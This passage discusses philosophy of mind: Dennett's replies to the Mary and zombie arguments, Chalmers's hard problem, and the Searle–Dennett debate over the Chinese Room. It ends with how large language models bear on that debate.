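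Dennett answers with another thought experiment. You want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to have your body frozen until then. A well-supplied building could house your capsule but couldn't move if something went wrong, so you design a giant robot to carry you, find energy and keep out of danger for four hundred years. You will be unconscious and unable to steer it, and you can't foresee what it will meet. Other people's robots may need the same fuel. Your robot will have to make its own plans, decide which robots to cooperate with, and perhaps take up projects you never thought of.

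Anyone who believes that only humans have original meaning has to say that the robot's plans have only derived meaning, because you built it for your own purposes. Dennett then points out that we are in the same position, since our bodies are, in the biologist Richard Dawkins's phrase, survival machines for our genes. If being a survival machine for something else makes the robot's meaning derived, then ours is derived too, and if ours is still real meaning, the robot's can be as well. In his *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett recalls that he was "initially dumfounded" when philosophers dismissed this as too radical, since the biology behind it was uncontroversial.

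One weakness in the comparison is that you wanted something when you built the robot, but genes don't want anything. So it is odd to say that we got our meaning from them the way a map gets its meaning from a mapmaker. Someone could reply that our meaning is original because nobody gave it to us. But then "original" only describes where our meaning came from, not anything we can do with our thoughts that the robot couldn't do with its own, yet people who insist on the distinction usually think that the robot lacks something.

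### Mary and the zombies

Someone can accept all of this about meaning and still think a machine would feel nothing. Two famous thought experiments support that view, and Dennett tests both by varying their details.

The first thought experiment comes from a 1982 paper by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour and colour vision. One day she leaves and sees something red. Most people feel sure that she learns what red looks like, which would mean that some facts about colour are not physical.

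Dennett focuses on the word "every". He thinks that people imagine somebody who knows a great many physical facts rather than all of them. In his own ending to the story, Mary's captors try to fool her by making a bright blue banana the first coloured thing she sees. She can tell that it is the wrong colour because she already knew exactly how blue and yellow things would affect her nervous system, down to the thoughts they would prompt. Dennett claims only that the usual telling doesn't prove that Mary learns something, not that his version proves she learns nothing.

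Defenders of the Mary argument can accept that she would pass the banana test. She might identify blue from her own reactions, much as a person who had never felt heat could read a thermometer, without having known in advance what blue would look like. Her complete physical knowledge guarantees that she knew this only if what blue looks like is a physical fact, which is what the two sides disagree about. The thought experiment is therefore weak evidence for either side. Jackson later gave up his own conclusion.

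A philosophical zombie is a being that is physically identical to a person and behaves the same way, but has no conscious experience. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that because we can coherently conceive of such a being, consciousness must be something beyond the physical facts. Dennett's "zimbo" is a zombie that also monitors its own inner states, and monitors that monitoring. It complains of headaches, lies awake wondering whether it is a zombie, and decides that it can't be. Any zombie that behaves exactly as we do would have to be a zimbo. Dennett suspects that people who think they are conceiving of a zombie leave out this self-monitoring and picture something more like a sleepwalker.

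Defenders answer that the definition of a zombie already included all these abilities, so adding them one by one changes nothing. Dennett compares his opponents to the vitalists, who thought life would remain unexplained after biologists had accounted for growth, reproduction and repair. Chalmers replies in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* that the vitalists doubted whether a mechanism could do those things, and had nothing left to explain once it turned out that one could. He grants that a mechanism can do everything a conscious person does, but says experience still needs explaining.

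This is the best reply available to defenders of the zombie argument, but it requires Chalmers to explain why his conviction that he is conscious is better evidence than his zombie twin's. The twin writes the same books about consciousness, with the same physical causes, and is wrong. Chalmers would say that he has the experience itself as evidence, but his twin would say the same.

### The Tuned Deck

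Chalmers separates the "easy problems" of explaining what the mind does, such as how it tells things apart and reports on itself, from the "hard problem" of why any of this comes with experience. Dennett can't find a part of this distinction to vary, as he would in a thought experiment, so he tells a story about a card trick. Ralph Hull, a magician from Crooksville, Ohio, baffled other magicians with a trick he called the Tuned Deck. As Dennett tells it in *Explaining the "Magic" of Consciousness*, Hull would riffle the cards by his ear, pretend to listen to their vibrations, and find whatever card a spectator had picked.

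Other magicians suspected that Ralph Hull used a familiar method for his card trick "The Tuned Deck", so they made it impossible for him to use that method. He did the trick anyway by switching to another method they also knew, and when they ruled that one out, he switched again. Nobody worked it out in his lifetime. The deception lay entirely in the word "The", which made them look for one secret when he was using several ordinary tricks.

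Dennett suggests that Chalmers has unintentionally done the same thing with "the Hard Problem". Perhaps there are only the easy problems, and we think something is left over because we have added them up wrongly. Déjà vu, one of his examples, could happen because a signal reaches the brain's familiarity detector by two routes and the slower copy meets the trace left by the faster one, or because the detector misfires. Both would feel exactly the same, so the person couldn't tell which had happened, or that the explanation was so mundane.

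The comparison is imperfect because Hull could have settled the matter by listing all his methods, whereas nobody has a complete list of explanations for what the mind does. A defender of the hard problem will add that Hull's trick worked on a conscious audience. Dennett answers by breaking the audience down too, into the same cascade of simpler agents. He says a good theory should make a conscious mind look like "an abandoned factory", full of humming machinery with nobody home. He quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor's protest that if a community of computers lives in his head, "there had also better be somebody who is in charge".

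Dennett concedes that the card trick is not a proof. "I cannot prove that there is no Hard Problem," he writes, adding that Chalmers cannot prove that there is one. In the 2013 book he says that Chalmers has a single potent intuition, "hard to deny but otherwise theoretically inert", because it predicts nothing new and explains nothing else. That is a good reason for scientists to get on with the easy problems. It is a weaker reason to think the intuition false, since Chalmers offered experience as the thing to be explained, not as a theory that might explain something else.

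## The dispute with Searle over the Chinese Room

Like Chalmers, John Searle granted that a machine could behave as a person does, but he denied that a computer could understand a word of a conversation just by running a program. He rejected "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind, but had no objection to using computers as tools for studying the mind.

Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) started from programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Anyone who hears this knows he didn't eat the hamburger, although that is never stated. Schank's programs could also answer questions like whether he ate it, because they held information about what usually happens in restaurants.

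Searle imagines doing the program's job himself. He is locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing, which to him is just squiggles. People give him a second batch and then a third, with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and passing other symbols back. He doesn't know that the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and call what he passes back answers. With practice and good enough rules, his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He also gets stories in English and answers questions about them in the ordinary way. People outside can't tell from his answers that he understands the English stories but not the Chinese ones.

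In its strongest form the argument runs like this:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything running it thereby understands Chinese.
2. Someone who knows no Chinese could run that program by hand, going only by the shapes of the symbols.
3. That person would not understand Chinese.
4. Nothing else in the room would understand it either, because symbols don't acquire a meaning when somebody shuffles them according to rules.
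5. So the program could run without anything understanding Chinese, and strong AI is false.

Step 4 rests on Searle's principle that syntax is not enough for semantics, that is, rules about the form of symbols can't give them a meaning. He accepts that some machines can think, since he regards brains as machines. He also rejects Dennett's "sorta" as a compromise. He says he understands German a little, but a computer's understanding "is zero".

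Most critics accept step 3 and reject step 4. They argue that the man is only one part of a system that includes the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Dennett also gives this answer, known as the systems reply.

### Bits of paper

Searle could hardly take the systems reply seriously. He asked how adding some "bits of paper" to a man who doesn't understand Chinese could produce something that does. Dennett thinks the argument gets much of its persuasive force from this phrase. When he and Hofstadter reprinted Searle's paper in *The Mind's I*, they accused Searle, in a reply apparently written by Hofstadter, of switching programs halfway through. Searle first has the reader picture somebody working through a program like Schank's, which would already take days or weeks of drudgery. Then, without comment, he replaces it with a program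 that can pass for a Chinese speaker in any conversation, and whose rules might fill millions or billions of pages. Hofstadter concluded that nearly all of the understanding must lie in those pages and practically none in the man.

Dennett repeats this diagnosis in the 2013 chapter. According to Sandis, he maintains that Searle's phrase plays down "the size and complexity of the software". He also wants readers to put back what the story leaves out, such as learning new things and using old knowledge in new cases. Suppose the people outside pass in a joke about a lawyer, ask why it is funny, and then ask for a version about a dentist. Rules that can handle these requests must somehow encode a great deal about lawyers, dentists and jokes. Dennett thinks that once readers consider such details, it is no longer obvious that nothing in the room understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's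 *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes him as calling the argument "clearly a fallacious and misleading" one.

A reader who has worked through the register machine by hand has already been in the position of the man in the room, since you can follow the adding program without knowing that it adds. The addition isn't in the processor alone, because the same processor copies numbers if you give it a different program. So the man's inability to understand Chinese is no better evidence about the whole room than the processor's inability to understand arithmetic is about the whole machine. But Searle would accept the comparison and say that the whole machine doesn't understand arithmetic either. The exercise gives the reader a reason to look for understanding in the whole system, but it doesn't show that the system understands anything.

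### Turning the knobs on the room

Hofstadter treated the Chinese Room as one setting of a device with five knobs. He compared it with a story by the philosopher John Haugeland, which has the knobs in other positions:

| Knob | Searle's room | Haugeland's story |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Paper and symbols | Neurons and chemicals |
| Level of detail | Concepts and ideas | Neurons firing |
| Size of the whole | A room | A brain |
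| Operator | A human being | A tiny demon |
| Operator's speed | One step every few seconds | Fast enough to keep up with a brain |

In Haugeland's story, a woman's neurons can no longer send chemical signals to each other. A demon in her head stimulates each neuron when the signal should have arrived, so her brain works as before. The demon does not know what she is thinking. The question is whether she still understands what she says.

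Searle said the woman understands, because "her neurons still have the right causal powers" and only need some help. Hofstadter pointed out that Searle was now listening to the woman and ignoring the operator, as the systems reply recommends for the room. He then turned two more knobs, the size of her brain and the speed of the demon. If her brain were the size of the Earth, a human-sized demon could do the job at a human pace, and it is hard to see why that should make her stop understanding.

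Searle answered in The New York Review of Books in April 1982, when he reviewed *The Mind's I*. He said that the demon restores the powers of a brain, whereas defenders of the systems reply claim that a system made of anything could have a mind. His position is consistent, but he has now accepted that a system can understand when its operator doesn't, so step 3 doesn't support step 4. Searle needs a reason other than the man's ignorance to think that paper can't do what neurons do.

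Searle also argued that the systems reply would put minds everywhere. One can describe a stomach as processing information, so by the same reasoning it should understand something. Hofstadter replied that you can read anything into anything if you make up the code afterwards, even a Chopin concerto into the bubbles of a fizzy drink. A mind needs representations that it keeps up to date, under a code that stays the same over time. The room's answers meet at least the second condition, since a Chinese speaker can read tomorrow's answers in the same language as today's, but nobody can read a stomach's activity that way.

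### The exchange of 1982

In his review, Searle also accused his opponents of fabricating a quotation. They had misquoted his "bits of paper" as "a few slips of paper" five times. Dennett apologised in a letter that The New York Review of Books printed that June. He called the mistake inadvertent and said that correcting it would not require changing another word or comma of their case. Searle replied that the mistake did matter, because he had made clear that the program would take up a very large number of bits of paper. He was entitled to the correction, but his opponents' complaint about the picture still holds, because someone can know that a program is enormous and still picture a man with a notepad.

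Dennett suggested a fairer picture, a person together with the Library of Congress and its staff, which sounds more like a system with abilities that none of its parts has. He had also said that he understands English but his brain doesn't, which Searle jokingly compared to saying "I digest pizza; my stomach and my digestive tract don't." Dennett told him to change the verb, and asked whether Searle's stomach *eats* pizza and which part of him *enjoys* it. A system can understand Chinese without having a part that does, just as a person can enjoy a pizza without having a pizza-enjoying part.

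Searle agreed that wholes have properties their parts lack, such as the liquidity of water, and said he had never denied it. He objected that neither the man nor the system, even one as big as the Library of Congress, has any way of attaching a meaning to the symbols. He then imagined the man memorising the rule book, doing all the calculations in his head and leaving the room. Everything in the system is now in the man. Searle concluded that since the man still doesn't understand Chinese, neither does the system.

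Hofstadter had objected that nobody could memorise so much. Searle called this true but irrelevant, and he was right, because his conclusion is about what follows from running a program, not how good human memories are.

The two men also disagreed about simulation. Searle often pointed out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a fire to burn down the neighbourhood, and he thought it just as foolish to expect simulated understanding to understand. Dennett replied that a computer running an oil refinery really controls it, rather than simulating control. Imitating some things, such as control, produces the real thing, though imitating a fire does not. Searle's comparison assumes that understanding is like fire in this respect, which is what he was trying to prove.

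### A second mind in the same head

Searle's reply about memorising depends on the inference that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, no part of him does. The philosopher Jack Copeland rejects this inference. He notes that parts of our brains may solve the equations we need to catch a cricket ball, though we couldn't solve them ourselves. If so, part of a person can do something that the person can't.

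The program Searle memorises might create a second mind, much as a computer can run a virtual machine. David Cole argued for this by imagining a longer conversation. If someone asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers won't be about Searle but will reflect the memories and opinions that the program supplies. If the program also answered in Korean, with different memories and a denial of knowing any Chinese, there would seem to be two speakers besides Searle, whose own mind would only do the work of running the program.

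Searle had already considered a version of this in 1980. He replied that the two subsystems in the man are not remotely alike. The English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". He argued that the only reason to credit the Chinese one with understanding is that it gives the right answers, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough. The physicist Roger Penrose found it very implausible that carrying out a procedure could create a disembodied understanding that has no effect on the person's own consciousness. Christian Kaernbach tested the idea empirically and reported a negative result in 2005.

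Penrose's doubt has little force against anyone who already thinks that brains create minds out of cells that know nothing about it. Searle's objection is stronger. Cole's interview shows that if anyone understands the Chinese questions, it isn't Searle, but a character in a novel can also have a height and eat breakfast. To show that the second speaker is more than a character, we need an account of how its symbols come to mean anything.

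Dennett and many others have supported some form of the proposal to put the computer in a robot, so that its symbol for hamburgers has some connection with hamburgers. Searle replied by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of his Chinese symbols now come from a camera and others move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this, and they are still squiggles to him. This reply again relies on what the operator understands, although the example of the woman with the demon showed that the operator may be the wrong person to ask.

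### Does a mind have to be fast?

In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett (1987) suggested that no electronic computer might be able to control the quick, intelligent behaviour of a human being, because none could run the right program fast enough. This claim resembles Searle's conclusion but has a different basis. An animal that locates a predator too late to escape is not intelligent in any useful sense. Dennett imagined two machines running the same program, one of them made of beer cans and string and about a million times slower. Only the fast one could guide a body through the world, and he was willing to say that only the fast one literally has a mind.

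He therefore thought biology might matter a great deal. He cited an estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a hundred thousand times more than the best parallel computers of the day. If neurons also compute with their individual molecules, electronics might never catch up. He called this speculative, but said he would bet that anything as clever in real time as the robot C-3PO from *Star Wars* had an organic brain controlling it. The bet looks worse now that electronic machines converse faster than people do, though matching C-3PO would also require walking around.

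The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagreed that slowness rules out thought. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages. This seems right about understanding, even if Dennett is right about practical intelligence. Speed still affects our intuition about the room. Paul and Patricia Churchland imagined somebody waving a magnet in a dark room, seeing no light, and concluding that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves, when in fact the magnet's waves oscillate too slowly to be visible. Similarly, a man who takes centuries over each answer may seem not to understand only because he is slow.

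In the same chapter, Dennett rejected all three premises of a shorter version of Searle's argument: that programs are purely formal, that minds have contents, and that syntax is not enough for semantics. He replied that a program on a shelf is purely formal, but a running one is a physical process with effects. He argued that a program running on a fast enough machine can have derived meaning. He also thought that all meaning is derived, so minds don't have the intrinsic contents that Searle attributed to them.

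Chalmers supports the first of these replies with a parody of Searle's argument: recipes are purely formal, form is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe can't produce a cake. Searle could answer that the crumbliness comes from the flour and that the same recipe carried out with sand produces no cake, just as he thinks beer cans running the right program would not understand, though brains do. But then he needs to say what plays the role of flour in understanding, and "the causal powers of the brain" names it without explaining what it is.

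Dennett complained in The New York Review of Books in 1995 that Searle had never answered this chapter. Searle reread it and said that Dennett had changed the subject. Dennett had accused him of really arguing about consciousness, but Searle insisted that the man in the room does not understand Chinese at all, consciously or unconsciously. Searle also said that Dennett assumed that whatever behaves as if it has a mind must have one. That charge is fair against some of the chapter. The charge of changing the subject is harder to sustain, because in 2010 Searle himself summarised the Chinese Room as showing that a program is not sufficient "for consciousness or intentionality".

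Searle's argument fails as a proof because the man's ignorance doesn't establish that the system is ignorant, even if he memorises the rules. The points about speed, size and bits of paper are weaker. They explain why it seems so obvious that nothing in the room understands Chinese, which gives us a reason to distrust that impression, but the impression could still be correct. A person could accept all of these points and still think that syntax never produces semantics. To change that person's mind, Dennett has to defend his whole theory of meaning, including its unpopular claim that there is no original meaning anywhere.

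### The room after language models

Most philosophers still agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, a large poll of academic philosophers, about 67 percent of those who answered the question accepted or leaned towards this view, and about 18 percent took the opposite view. But philosophers can share this view and still reject Searle's conclusion. The Churchlands, for example, agree that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but they blame the kind of program it runs and think that a system organised more like a brain could understand.

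The program was imaginary when Searle wrote and for decades afterwards. In 2001 Robert Damper dismissed the thought experiment for that reason, saying that a program able to pass for a Chinese speaker was close to science fiction. Large language models, which learn to continue a passage by training on enormous amounts of text, have ended that objection. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, participants chatted by text with a person and a program for five minutes, then had to say which was the human. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to play a human character, 73 percent of the time.

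We can now also estimate how much paper and time the man would need. A language model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, would fill 200 million pages at 500 parameters to a page, which is within Hofstadter's guess. Such a model typically does about 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce each word or piece of a word. At one operation a second, the man would need more than six thousand years to produce each one.

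None of this affects the logic of Searle's argument or the systems reply. Searle meant his argument to cover every possible program, and a patient enough man could do a language model's arithmetic without understanding the conversation. But nobody wrote the language model's rules. Schank's group put the facts about restaurants into its programs by hand, so it was natural to say that the understanding was the group's. The developers of a language model don't know in advance what it will say about hamburgers, and have to study it to find out how it arrives at an answer.

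Whether the word "hamburger" means anything to a language model depends on which theory of meaning is right. Some philosophers think a state gets its meaning from its connections to other states in the same system, and language models have plenty of those. Others think meaning requires the right causal connection to actual hamburgers. A model trained only on text has at most an indirect one, through the people who wrote the text, while a model that also uses cameras or controls a robot has a more direct one. For Searle, neither the internal connections nor the causal ones would be enough.

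Asking language models whether they understand doesn't help settle the dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia records that in 2024 ChatGPT said it understood English words but, when asked about Searle, agreed that his argument applied to it and that it lacked genuine comprehension. The encyclopedia treats the contradiction as a sign that such systems did not yet understand language. But a model learns from text that includes decades of argument about the Chinese Room, and its developers train it further on how to talk about itself. Either answer could come from that training, whether or not the model understands anything.

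Late in life, Dennett was concerned about the people who talk to conversational programs. In "The Problem With Counterfeit People", a 2023 essay in The Atlantic, he argued that companies should not be allowed to make programs that pass for human beings, just as forgers are not allowed to pass off counterfeit money. He thought that people, even experts, find it almost impossible not to treat anything that talks sensibly to them as a person.
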